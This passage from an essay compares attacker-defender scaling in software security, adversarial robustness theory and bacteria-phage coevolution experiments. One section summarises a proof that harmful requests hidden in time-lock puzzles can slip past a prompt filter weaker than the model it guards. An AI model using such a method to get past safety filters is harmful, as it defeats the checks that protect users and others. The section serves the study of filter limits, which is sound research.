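where K depends on the initial quality of the code. One way to get this result is to spread the flaws evenly over a logarithmic scale of difficulty. There are then as many flaws that take between 1,000 and 10,000 hours to find as flaws that take between 10,000 and 100,000.

If a defender searches for D hours and an attacker then searches for a much shorter time, A, the attacker will find about K × A/D new flaws on average, where K is a constant. Doubling both efforts leaves that number unchanged, so the slope is 1. More testing still lowers the risk from a given amount of attacker effort, but halving that risk requires doubling the total testing.

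Anderson used this theorem to argue that publishing source code, which makes flaws easier to find, helps attackers and defenders equally. The proof assumes many independent flaws, random discovery and immediate repair. Anderson did not think real systems met those conditions, and offered the theorem as a way to identify which departures from them matter.

It is hard to tell whether real software is closer to the equal-difficulty model or to this one. Rescorla studied databases of reported flaws and found that discovery depleted the supply very slowly, if at all. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), estimated that the OpenBSD operating system was running out of flaws. Using more data, Ozment and Stuart Schechter later found that the decline was slower and began later than that estimate implied. Slow depletion is consistent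 with flaws that vary widely in difficulty, but also with the worked model at k = 1, where the defender has found only 1% of the flaws. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by tracking a program through a very large increase in search effort.

### How often two people find the same flaw

In the equal-difficulty model, the share of all flaws that the defender has found is also the chance that the defender has found any particular flaw the attacker has found. At the turning point, it is 63%. Researchers can count how often someone reports a flaw that another person has already reported, even though they can't count the flaws nobody has found.

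| Study | Software | Share of flaws rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | just under 8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable releases | 8.6% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, stable releases | 9.3% |

Ozment's figure rests on only 14 rediscovered flaws. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used more than 2,600 flaws and found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%. They corrected an earlier version that had counted some Chrome duplicates that came from Google's automated testing or from one person reporting twice. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues analyzed over 25,000 reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind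 Chrome, and about 6,000 for Firefox.

If the defender had found 10% of the flaws, the worked model would put the turning point about ten times further on. Inferring that share from these figures would be bold. People are unlikely to report a flaw again once the developer has patched it, so the rates understate how often they would find the same flaw if it stayed open. In Atefi and colleagues' data, the average wait for a patch in stable releases was 81 days for Chromium and 74 for Firefox. The rates also count any second reporter, which differs from measuring the chance that a whole community of defenders finds a particular attacker's flaw.

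Rediscovery also tends to come quickly. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report. Patching explains part of this, but people may also be using the same ideas about where to look. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for three years. A flaw known only to an attacker may be less likely to stay secret than its age suggests if a new technique has just made it easy to find.

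Whether attackers and defenders look in the same places matters more for scaling. Atefi and colleagues found significant differences between the kinds of flaw that browser makers' own teams, outside bug hunters and attackers find. Suppose that 10% of the flaws in the worked model are a hundred times harder for the defender to find but no harder for the attacker. At k = 1,000, the attacker then has about 90 usable flaws instead of 0.05, because the defender has found nearly all of the other 90% but few of these.

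Similar tools have the opposite effect. If both sides search in the same order with the same program, the side with less computing power finds only flaws that the other has already found. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automation to make discoveries more alike, which they found would favor the defender. Using the same AI models for attack and defense could therefore be good for security, provided the defenders search first and fix what they find.

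A single repair can also remove many related flaws. Anderson suggested in 2001 that a new compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable form, might remove every flaw of one common type. However, discovering one flaw can also lead attackers to many related ones. For about 20 years, few outsiders paid attention to the security processors that protect bank cards' PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

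### Sharing signals across many targets

Defenders also watch for intruders, and this work gets harder as an organization adds laptops, email accounts and cloud services. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a defender with N such attack surfaces. Its arms race ratio, R, is the increase in the chance of a breach from one more unit of AI investment by the attacker, divided by the decrease from one more unit by the defender. When R is below 1, the defender's next unit has the larger effect.

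If the defender's capacity to process warning signals is fixed and divides equally among the surfaces, the ratio before either side invests is

R = α × N / (δ × s × (1 + γ × (N − 1)))

Here α is the strength of the attacker's AI, δ is the effectiveness of the defender's, and s is the capacity for handling signals. γ is how much a signal from one surface helps detect attacks on another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The table uses α = 1 and δ × s = 10.

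| Surfaces | R with γ = 0 | R with γ = 0.1 | R with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.1 |

With full sharing, N cancels out of the formula, and Bono describes the attacker's advantage from extra surfaces as "completely neutralized." Sharing signals removes the effect of extra surfaces on the ratio, making the defender's money as effective at a hundred surfaces as at one, but the risk of at least one breach still rises with the number of surfaces. If each surface has an independent 1% chance of a breach, an organization with a hundred surfaces has a 63% chance of at least one.

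Bono treats γ as given, with no cost, and doesn't estimate it from data. Sharing can't stop an intruder who arrives through a trusted supplier's software, though it may help detect what the intruder does next. Companies will probably also share too little, because a company that contributes its signals helps everyone else and captures only part of the benefit. Bono offers this last point as an economic argument and doesn't derive it from the model.

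The ratio R compares one unit of effort on each side, so it doesn't show what happens when both sides double their effort. Bono's formula for the chance of a breach can be used to calculate this, and the result is nearly the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's. The formula assumes that the attacker's AI strengthens attacks and weakens existing defenses, for example by learning to evade a detector. Suppose one attack surface starts with a 10% chance of a breach, attack strength grows as √(1 + a) with the attacker's investment a, the effectiveness of defenses shrinks as 1/(1 + a), and each unit of fresh defense has a strength of 5. If each side invests one unit, the chance of a breach falls to about 4%. At ten units each it is 6%, and at a hundred it is 16%.

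The two models differ in how long defensive work lasts. Once a maintainer fixes a software flaw, it stays fixed however hard attackers search. A detector that recognizes last year's attacks loses value as attackers change their methods. If attackers and defenders increase their effort equally, the increase is therefore more likely to favor defenders who can repair flaws than defenders who can only detect attempts to exploit them.

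### How much data robustness needs

Unlike fixing a flaw in a program, training a model to resist one harmful input may leave slightly different inputs that still work. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, so no developer can deal with them one at a time. A developer can approach full coverage only if each round of training also blocks many untried inputs. Theorists have proved several bounds on what this requires.

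Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simple case in which a learner has to tell two classes apart using d measurements. Each measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise of size up to a constant times d^(1/4). One measurement is weak evidence of the class, but all d together separate the classes well. If the constant is small enough, the learner needs only one labeled example to learn a classifier that is right 99% of the time.

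Now let an attacker shift every measurement by up to ε. A simple classifier gives each measurement a weight and adds up the results. After one example, those weights are mostly noise of size d^(1/4). By pushing every measurement in the worst direction, the attacker can change the total by about ε × d × d^(1/4), while the real difference between the classes contributes only about d. Averaging n examples cuts the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. The learner therefore needs roughly

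n ≈ ε² × √d

examples before the real difference outweighs the attack. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better, however much computing power it has. For a fixed ε, a hundred times as many measurements requires about ten times as many examples, and resisting shifts twice as large requires four times as many.

This limit holds strictly for that distribution, but it doesn't directly bind systems that handle photographs or prompts, which aren't drawn from two clouds of random numbers. The same paper gives a case where robustness can require no extra data. If every measurement is exactly +1 or −1, like a black-and-white pixel, a classifier can first round each measurement to the nearer value. That undoes any shift smaller than 1, and one example can be enough again. A good design can therefore save a defender from collecting much more data. Nobody has an equally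 simple method for photographs, and Schmidt and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks resist attacks far better on their training images than on new ones, as we would expect if they had too little data.

### How large a robust model must be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, a robust model needs. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For a model with p parameters that fits n training examples of d dimensions each, they proved that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

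L ≥ √(n × d / p)

Roughly n parameters are enough to memorize n training examples, but a smooth fit needs about n × d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each. If a model fits them with 60,000 parameters, its Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit change in input, is at least about 28. Lowering that bound to 1 takes about 47 million parameters.

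The proof assumes that the labels are noisy and that the model fits the training data closely enough to have partly memorized the noise. It also assumes that the inputs are spread out as high-dimensional random data usually are, and that the parameters aren't extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that real images have fewer effective dimensions than pixels, which would reduce the required model size.

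Many image classifiers memorize their training data, so the law is at least relevant to them. It doesn't set a minimum size for a jailbreak-resistant chatbot, because a language model need not memorize most of its training text and a jailbreak may be a completely rewritten request instead of a tiny change to an input. The law is also only a lower limit on size, so an enormous model can still be fragile. It suggests why larger models might be easier to defend but can't predict the slopes that experimenters measure.

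### Limits on filtering prompts

Many developers put a filter in front of a model to block harmful requests, and to save money the filter is often much smaller than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in size can let harmful requests through. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of hiding a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set number of steps that can't be reduced by using more computers at once.

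An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes more steps to solve than the filter can perform but fewer than the model can. The filter cannot distinguish this puzzle from one containing a harmless request, so it has to block both or let both through. If it lets them through, the model solves the puzzle and answers the harmful request. If a developer doubles the filter's computing power, the attacker has to make a puzzle with twice as many steps, but this takes almost no extra work because, in the standard construction, whoever makes the puzzle has a shortcut. Increasing the filter's computing power therefore barely increases the attacker's work until the filter can do as much computation as the model, at which point the attack stops working.

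The theorem assumes that such puzzles are secure and that the model is able and willing to solve them. It shows that some models have no efficient filter of this kind, but not that this is true of every model in use. A developer can also block all unreadable text, which means refusing some harmless requests, or inspect the model's reasoning and answer after it has solved the puzzle. However, Ball and colleagues identify a setting in which checking answers is also intractable, and conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. For real systems, the result most clearly rules out relying on a weak filter to protect a strong model that will decode whatever a user sends.

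## Laboratory contests between bacteria and phages

A researcher can put one strain of bacteria and one phage in a flask, keep everything else out, and run the same contest a dozen times. Bacteria also divide fast enough to go through hundreds of generations in a few months.

### How the experiments run

Most of these experiments use serial transfer. The researcher mixes bacteria and phages in a tube of nutrient broth, lets the bacteria grow, moves a small share of the culture (often 1%) into fresh broth, and repeats. Others use continuous culture, in which fresh broth flows steadily into a vessel called a chemostat while old broth flows out. In both methods, dilution removes any phage population that stops reproducing. With 1% transfers, phages must multiply a hundredfold between transfers to maintain their numbers.

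The researcher also freezes samples along the way. Castledine, Padfield and colleagues (2025), in *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community*, stored a sample every week at −70°C. For a time-shift assay, they thawed bacteria from one date and tested whether phages from another date, applied in drops, could infect them. The invented results below show the share of week-8 bacteria that resist phages from each week.

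| Phages from week | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-race dynamics | 99% | 95% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Fluctuating selection | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

In the arms race, bacteria resist almost all phages from the distant past and almost none from the distant future, because resistance and infectivity both keep broadening. Under fluctuating selection, they best resist phages from two weeks earlier, which killed the previously common types of bacteria. They resist phages from week 2 poorly, because those phages had adapted to a type of bacterium that has since become common again.

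The two rows are identical from week 6 to week 10, so a researcher who tests only neighboring dates can't tell the patterns apart. Testing only bacteria and phages from the same week is even less informative, since the result could be 50% every time under either pattern. Penczykowski and colleagues therefore stress the need to test bacteria from several past dates. They describe a test in which phages from horse chestnut leaves were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting bacteria from four months earlier, a pattern consistent with fluctuating selection.

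The fluctuating pattern can also show which side adapts faster. If the phages do, they will have caught up with the current bacteria, and resistance will be lowest against phages from the same week. If the bacteria do, resistance should be highest against those phages, according to *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025).

### Why the early races stopped

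Early researchers mostly used *Escherichia coli* B, a long-established laboratory strain, and phages such as T2, T4 and T7. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) reports that these contests ended after 0.5 to 1.5 cycles. In a full cycle, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages then evolve a way around it. The contests therefore ended with resistance that the phages had not overcome, either the first that the bacteria evolved or the second.

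In 1985, Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin attributed this to bacteria having far more possible mutations that alter or remove a receptor, the surface molecule to which the phage attaches, than the phage has mutations that let it attach again.

Phages mutate faster than bacteria. Jdeed and colleagues collect estimates of about one error per 10 billion DNA letters copied in bacteria, and one per 1 to 10 million in some phages. But if a phage needs two particular changes at once, each with a one in 10 million chance, only one in 100 trillion copies will have both.

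Lenski and Levin also estimated how long the phages would need to produce a suitable mutant. Dennehy reports that they considered a 15-milliliter chemostat with a million phages per milliliter and estimated that such a mutant would appear in the whole population at a rate of 1.6 × 10^−5 per hour. The average wait is then 62,500 hours, or more than seven years.

That figure depends on the size of the vessel. A 15-liter chemostat with the same density would hold a thousand times as many phages, and the wait would be under three days. The bacteria would gain much less from the larger vessel, since they already produce resistant mutants quickly. If the estimate is right, larger populations on both sides would have helped the phages more in this case, but only until the bacteria evolved resistance that no available phage mutation could overcome.

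Koskella and Brockhurst suggest that the choice of strains also affected how long the races lasted. *E. coli* B has defects in its lipopolysaccharide, a surface molecule that many phages use as a receptor. Its phages had grown on it for many generations before researchers could freeze them, and may have become too specialized to change. Several bacteria that coevolved for longer had come from nature more recently, including one from a sugar beet leaf and one from an outbreak of diarrhea. This can't be the whole explanation, because researchers also saw short races in cholera and various marine bacteria.

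### A race that lasted, then slowed

In 2002, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported arms-race dynamics between the sugar beet bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* SBW25 and a phage called Φ2. The escalation lasts about 200 to 250 bacterial generations.

The asymmetry that Lenski and Levin described exists here too. A single mutation can make the bacteria resistant to many phages, whereas the phages seem to need several successive mutations to infect many bacteria. The phages still acquired those mutations, so the asymmetry alone does not stop an arms race.

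*Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (Hall et al., 2011) showed that the escalation then slows. The study combined tests of resistance and infectivity with data on the gene for the phage's tail fiber, which helps determine which bacteria the phage can infect. The range of phages that the bacteria resisted and the range of bacteria that the phages infected both leveled off. Fluctuating selection continued throughout and became more important.

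They attribute the slowdown to worsening trade-offs. Resistance mutations that alter lipopolysaccharide impair the cell, and phages that can infect many types of bacteria seem to reproduce more slowly. Dennehy supports this explanation by noting that some populations did produce bacteria that resisted every phage tested and phages that infected every bacterium tested, so the necessary mutations were available. More mutations would probably not have kept the race going, because further resistance or infectivity would have harmed the organisms more than it helped them.

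An experiment that ended at generation 200 would have shown only the arms race. Other pairs of bacteria and phages have also coevolved for many rounds. Marston, Pierciey and colleagues (2012) kept the marine bacterium *Synechococcus* and a phage in chemostats for six months and saw several cycles of adaptation and counter-adaptation. Dennehy counted at least four.

### Phages that persist because resistance leaks

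Phages often survive for a long time in cultures where almost every bacterium resists them. *Coevolution in Model Ecosystems with Escherichia coli and Coliphage Lambda·virulent* (Spanakis, 1981) found that a lytic form of the phage lambda persisted at very high densities after *E. coli* had evolved resistance. Such persistence does not by itself show that phages keep evolving to overcome the resistance.

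In *Leaky resistance and the conditions for the existence of lytic bacteriophage*, Chaudhry, Pleška and colleagues (2018) grew lytic lambda phage with *E. coli*. The phages persisted in all ten cultures grown in rich broth and in seven of twelve grown on the sugar maltose. After seven daily transfers, the researchers tested ten bacterial colonies from each culture. All of them resisted both the original phage and the phages living alongside them, so the phages had survived without evolving a way to infect the resistant bacteria.

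The phages survived by infecting bacteria that had lost their resistance. Lambda attaches to a protein called LamB, and mutations in a gene called *malT* can stop the cell from making it. The most common mutation duplicated 25 letters of *malT*, and cells often lose the extra copy and become susceptible again. Chaudhry and colleagues estimated that this happens about 5 × 10^−5 times per cell per hour. At that rate, a billion growing cells with the duplication would produce about 50,000 susceptible cells every hour. In other mutants, *malT* stayed mutated but a few cells still became susceptible, perhaps by making some LamB at random.

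To check that the phages weren't depending on leftover susceptible cells, the team started new cultures from 12 resistant mutants. Phages persisted for 18 transfers in eight of these cultures, but died out in every culture whose bacteria had a mutation in the gene for LamB itself. The usual alternative explanation is that resistance slows growth so much that susceptible bacteria keep coming back. In the team's model, this required a growth disadvantage of more than 20%, and they measured nothing close to that.

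An attacker's survival is therefore poor evidence that it has kept up with the defender, but survival gives it more time to adapt. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that leaky resistance could keep phages alive until a mutant appears that can infect the resistant bacteria.

### Lambda's second receptor

Justin Meyer and colleagues reported in 2012 that lambda can evolve to attach to a different protein, OmpF, through four mutations. Meyer estimated that all four had about a one in a thousand trillion trillion chance of arising at once (The New York Times, 2012), yet the phages repeatedly acquired them within weeks.

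The phages acquired the four mutations one step at a time. According to *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (2022), lambda is a poor infector at first, and the early mutations improve its ability to infect ordinary *E. coli*. Better phages put more pressure on the bacteria, so resistance spreads. Once resistant bacteria are common, further mutations toward using OmpF help only phages that already carry some of the earlier ones. Each side's improvement therefore helped produce the next one, and a calculation that assumes the four mutations arose all at once badly underestimates the phage's ability to evolve them.

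The new receptor didn't end the contest, because *E. coli* can change OmpF too, or alter a group of proteins that lambda needs to get its DNA into the cell. *More evolvable bacteriophages better suppress their host* explains that these last changes usually come after the ones in *malT*, because *malT* mutates more often and its mutations may even give the cell a slight growth advantage. The bacteria thus tend to start with a common defense that does little harm to their growth, and still have others when it fails.

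### When the bacterium must match the phage

Bacteria can also defend themselves after a phage's DNA has entered the cell. More than 40% of bacteria have CRISPR, an immune system that stores short pieces of phage DNA, called spacers, in the bacterium's genome. If matching DNA enters again, the system cuts it.

The bacterium needs a spacer that matches the phage's DNA, and the phage can escape through a small change in the matching stretch. This reverses the asymmetry that Lenski and Levin described. Koskella and Brockhurst cite evidence that phages readily escape this way.

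The bacteria also have an advantage, because they can copy a piece of the current phage's DNA, called a spacer, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Koskella and Brockhurst describe an experiment with *Streptococcus thermophilus* in which every bacterium had acquired at least one spacer against the phage within a week. The spacers differed greatly from cell to cell. The phages varied far less, and three single-letter mutations had each spread to more than 88% of them.

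Only one of the three changes was in a stretch that a spacer could target, so this experiment is weak evidence that phages escape easily. It does suggest why escaping one spacer may not be enough, even when it is easy. A phage that changes one stretch of DNA can infect the cells that rely on that stretch to recognize it, but neighboring cells may recognize it by a different stretch.

### Three pairs in one tube

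Almost all of these experiments involve one kind of bacterium and one kind of phage. Castledine and colleagues instead grew three species of soil bacteria for eight weeks, each with a phage that infects only that species. They grew each pair alone and all three pairs together, with six cultures of each kind, and measured resistance to the original phages after two weeks.

| Bacterium | Resistant when alone with its phage | Resistant in the community |
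|---|---|---|
| *Ochrobactrum* | 54.2% | 0% |
| *Pseudomonas* | 6.9% | 0% |
| *Variovorax* | 100% | 90.3% |

All three rates were lower in the community, but only the drop in *Ochrobactrum* was statistically significant. By week six, 4% of *Ochrobactrum* in the community resisted the original phage.

A growth penalty for resistance doesn't seem to explain this, because resistant *Ochrobactrum* grew to about the same density as susceptible *Ochrobactrum*, with or without the other species. Castledine and colleagues think that mutations, encounters with phages, or both were rarer in the community. After two weeks without phages, competition had reduced *Ochrobactrum* to about a third of the density it reached alone. In the cultures with phages, its phage was on average about 15 times scarcer in the community than when *Ochrobactrum* was the only bacterial species. The larger drop in phages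 suggests that rarer encounters mattered more than fewer mutations, though the experiment didn't separate the two.

The lack of resistance hurt the bacteria. Phages reduced the density of *Ochrobactrum* by about 45% in the community but had no significant effect on it when it grew alone. Weaker selection on both sides left the defender worse off in this case, even though its phage also became rarer.

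The other two phages died out within four weeks, both alone and in the community. *Variovorax* had evolved resistance almost everywhere. The *Pseudomonas* phage disappeared even though few of the bacteria resisted it, probably because it was poorly adapted to that strain. A close relative of the phage infects another species.

*Ochrobactrum* and its phage were the only pair that coevolved, and they did so only when alone. The phage slowly became more infectious while the bacteria failed to respond, and by week six about 93% of the bacteria were susceptible to the phages living with them. Yet the bacteria were as numerous as in cultures without phages, so the phage's advantage in the assay did not mean it was doing much damage.

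### Which side usually leads

Bacteria usually lead when they can block a phage by altering or losing a receptor they can do without. Jdeed and colleagues judge that the evolution of resistance generally dominates these contests, and also point to bacteria's larger genomes, which offer more places for a useful mutation. Phages do better when the receptor is important to the cell, when they can acquire the mutations they need one at a time, or when the bacterium's defense depends on recognizing an exact sequence.

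The receptor can also affect whether escalation lasts. Jdeed and colleagues describe experiments with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and six phages. Phages that attached to pili, which the bacteria need for movement, produced fluctuating selection, and those that attached to lipopolysaccharide produced an arms race. In *P. fluorescens*, however, changes to lipopolysaccharide reduced fitness, so the type of receptor doesn't predict the outcome by itself. The outcome depends on how much a particular change harms a particular cell.

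The bacteria's record also reflects that falling behind is less dangerous for them than for phages. Rodriguez-Valera and Martin-Cuadrado point out that phages need bacteria to survive, but not the reverse. A phage population that falls too far behind dies out, while bacteria that fall behind often survive in smaller numbers and can still produce a resistant mutant. Over a long experiment, this favors the bacteria even if the two sides adapt equally fast.

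These results cannot give a reliable percentage of wins. The early work with *E. coli* B may make phages look less adaptable than they are in nature. Later work may exaggerate how often long races occur because, as Castledine and colleagues note, researchers usually study pairs they already know coevolve.

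## Experiments that changed how fast bacteria or phages could adapt

Researchers can intensify a contest between bacteria and phages in several ways. Shaking the culture makes them meet more often, richer broth supports larger populations, and adding organisms from other tubes introduces new mutations. Most researchers who tried this used *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and phage Φ2, the pair whose arms race lasts about 200 generations before it slows.

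### Shaking and feeding both sides

In still broth, phages don't reach every bacterium, and the ones they miss gain little from resistance. Shaking the broth exposes all the bacteria to phages. *Population mixing accelerates coevolution* (2003) reports that bacteria and phages coevolved about twice as fast in shaken cultures, where the bacteria ended up more resistant and the phages more infectious. Richer broth also speeds up coevolution, because populations are larger and because, as Koskella and Brockhurst explain, resistance slows growth less when food is plentiful.

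Both sides could adapt faster without either gaining an advantage, and extinctions are one way to see whether one did. In two experiments, the bacteria survived in all 60 cultures, but the phages often died out. Wright, Brockhurst and Harrison (2016), in *Ecological conditions determine extinction risk in co-evolving bacteria-phage populations*, grew 24 cultures for 40 days, six for each combination of rich or poor broth and shaken or still tubes. Zhao, Hao and Zhang (2017), in *Stability of A Coevolving Host-parasite System Peaks at Intermediate Productivity*, grew the same bacterium and phage for 40 days in 36 still cultures, 12 at each of three broth strengths.

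| Study | Broth strength | Phages died out, still | Phages died out, shaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | 1% | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wright and colleagues | 100% | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1% | 12 of 12 | not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10% | 4 of 12 | not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 9 of 12 | not tested |

Shaking the cultures helped the bacteria. Phages died out in nine of the 12 shaken cultures, compared with four of the 12 unshaken ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that the phage, Φ2, needs more mutations to adapt than the bacteria do, so it is at a disadvantage when both sides have to adapt faster.

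Phages did worst in the broth with the fewest nutrients, probably because their small populations produced too few useful mutations. They did best at the middle strength, where none of the eight phage populations that survived the first eight transfers later died out. In full-strength broth, where the race was faster, six of nine did. Zhao and colleagues think that at the middle strength, resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness too much for them to keep improving it.

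This looks like the pattern in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, where more effort on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. The resemblance may be superficial, because richer broth helped the bacteria partly by making resistance less harmful to their fitness, which is different from both sides increasing their effort.

The extinction counts also vary between laboratories. In still, full-strength broth, phages died out in one of six cultures in one study and nine of 12 in the other. Zhao and colleagues often saw extinctions in their Beijing laboratory, but extinctions were rare in earlier experiments, most of which were done at Oxford. They don't know why, but suggest that their phage stock may have picked up harmful mutations, or that a condition such as water quality differed. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

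More frequent contact may also change how bacteria and phages coevolve. In *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015) put *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 in undisturbed compost, compost stirred daily, and compost suspended in water and shaken continually, with six replicates of each. In the unmixed and stirred compost, bacteria were most resistant to phages from their own time, a sign of fluctuating selection. In the shaken suspension, resistance and infectivity both kept rising, as in an arms race.

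Adding nutrient broth to compost didn't have this effect. It made bacteria more numerous and phages scarcer, but selection still fluctuated. So how often bacteria and phages meet seems to matter more here than how much food there is. But the shaken cultures were in bottles of watery soil instead of trays of compost, so mixing wasn't the only difference.

### When conditions keep changing

An improvement needs time to spread through a population, and changing conditions can interrupt that spread. In *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, Harrison, Laine and colleagues (2013) switched cultures between full-strength and one-tenth-strength broth every two, four or eight days. Control cultures always received broth of the average strength. Each treatment had six cultures, and the experiment ran for 32 days.

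Bacterial resistance evolved more slowly with two-day switching than with a constant supply. With eight-day switching, both resistance and infectivity evolved faster than in the controls. Phages in all the switching treatments still ended up able to infect a narrower range of bacteria.

A separate test suggests why the timing mattered. Harrison and colleagues mixed two versions of the bacterium with different colors and watched for one to take over, which would mean it had acquired a useful mutation. In rich broth with phages, this took about a week on average. In poor broth, neither version took over during the 20-day test. Bacteria that get two days of rich broth at a time may therefore return to poor broth before a resistance mutation has spread.

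### Moving organisms between tubes

Morgan, Brockhurst and colleagues (2007) tested the effect of migration in *Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites*. They kept tubes of *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 in groups of three. Before each transfer to fresh broth, they mixed a share of the culture from each tube in a group and returned equal amounts to the tubes. The share was 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 50%, with six groups at each rate.

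Bacteria and phages migrated at the same rate, but the phages benefited more. Bacteria were less resistant to the phages in their own tube with any migration than with none. The team also tested each side against opponents from all the treatments. In these tests, phage infectivity increased with the migration rate up to about 1% per transfer and then leveled off, while bacterial resistance peaked at 1% and fell at higher rates.

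The phages had more to gain because they were short of useful variants. Their populations were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bacteria's, and their genomes were about a hundredth of the size. In an earlier experiment, the team had moved either phages or bacteria, but not both. Moving phages made them better adapted to their local bacteria, but moving bacteria did not affect local adaptation.

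Too much migration can remove the variety between populations that makes it useful. *The impact of parasite dispersal on antagonistic host-parasite coevolution* (2008) found that when only phages migrated, coevolution was fastest, and resistance and infectivity broadest, at intermediate rates. Koskella and Brockhurst conclude from such studies that migration speeds up coevolution below about 1% per generation, but that above about 10%, populations become so similar that they evolve roughly as fast as isolated ones. Morgan and colleagues' peak of 1% per transfer is well inside the helpful range, since each transfer spans about seven generations.

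Shaking and migration both intensified the contest, but shaking helped the bacteria and migration helped the phages. Shaking increases the need for new mutations, so the side that is short of them falls behind. Migration supplies new mutations, which help that side most. Predicting what happens when both sides double their effort therefore requires knowing what the extra effort produces.

### More mutations for the bacteria

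Raising one side's mutation rate tests evolutionary potential more directly. Arias-Sánchez and Hall (2016), in *Effects of antibiotic resistance alleles on bacterial evolutionary responses to viral parasites*, compared ten strains of *E. coli*, including a mutator, which mutates more often because its DNA repair is defective. They exposed each strain to one of three phages or to none, with 24 populations per combination, or 960 in all.

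After three days, phage T7 had wiped out 164 of the 240 populations exposed to it, and T4 had wiped out 37 of 240. None of the populations that died out were mutators, which have a higher mutation rate than the ordinary strain. The mutators also reached 4.6 times the density of the ordinary strain with T7 and 1.8 times with T4. Every strain survived the third phage, lambda. A higher mutation rate therefore helped most against phages to which other bacteria rarely evolved resistance in time.

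Three days is too short to show which side would win a long arms race. Arias-Sánchez and Hall think many of the resistance mutations had arisen before the phages arrived, so the experiment mostly measured how much resistance each strain already had. Over a longer period, a mutator accumulates more harmful mutations, and Koskella and Brockhurst cite evidence that these mutations do more damage in phage-resistant bacteria. The two also report that coevolution with phages favored higher bacterial mutation rates in laboratory broth but not in soil.

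Growth also matters, because a population that grows poorly produces fewer mutants. Even without phages, one streptomycin-resistant strain reached the lowest density of all the strains. T7 wiped out 92% of its populations and T4 wiped out 67%.

### Two attackers at once

An attacker can also gain from variety. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, used two versions of the phage Φ2 that differ at only eight places in their genomes. They grew 12 cultures of *P. fluorescens* per treatment for 12 days, with one version, the other, or half a dose of each.

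Bacteria and phages both kept improving when the bacteria faced only one of the two phages. When the bacteria faced both, they quickly became resistant and then stopped improving, while the phages kept improving. The share of bacteria that phages from the same day could infect rose from day 4 to day 8 and again by day 12. The bacteria were still far ahead, since about 91% of those sampled over the experiment resisted the phages living with them. It is unclear whether the phages would have caught up with more time.

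The likely reason is that bacteria couldn't easily resist both phages with one mutation. In a preliminary test, all the bacteria that evolved resistance to the second phage could still be infected by the first, and only about half of those that resisted the first also resisted the second. Castledine and colleagues add that changing the cell surface enough to block both may slow growth too much.

Bacteria can find it much harder to adapt to a phage and an antibiotic together than to either alone. In *Phages limit the evolution of bacterial antibiotic resistance in experimental microcosms*, *P. fluorescens* survived in every population exposed to the phage Φ2 and in half of those exposed to the antibiotic kanamycin. Only one of 24 populations exposed to both survived, presumably because a cell needed several resistance mutations at once.

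Attacking with several phages at once isn't always best, however. *Sequential phage delivery can outperform cocktails by delaying cross-resistance evolution* describes a test of T2 and a form of lambda previously evolved in the laboratory against *E. coli*. Giving T2 first and then lambda suppressed the bacteria more, and for longer, than giving both together, but the reverse order did not. As the title suggests, the danger is cross-resistance, in which bacteria that adapt to one phage also become harder for the other to infect, making the second phage less useful.

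### Training phages before the contest

An attacker can also practice before the real contest begins. Doctors would like to use phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but bacteria often become resistant to the phages within days. In phage training, researchers let a phage evolve against the target bacterium before using it. The closest equivalent in machine learning is adversarial training, although there the defender practices.

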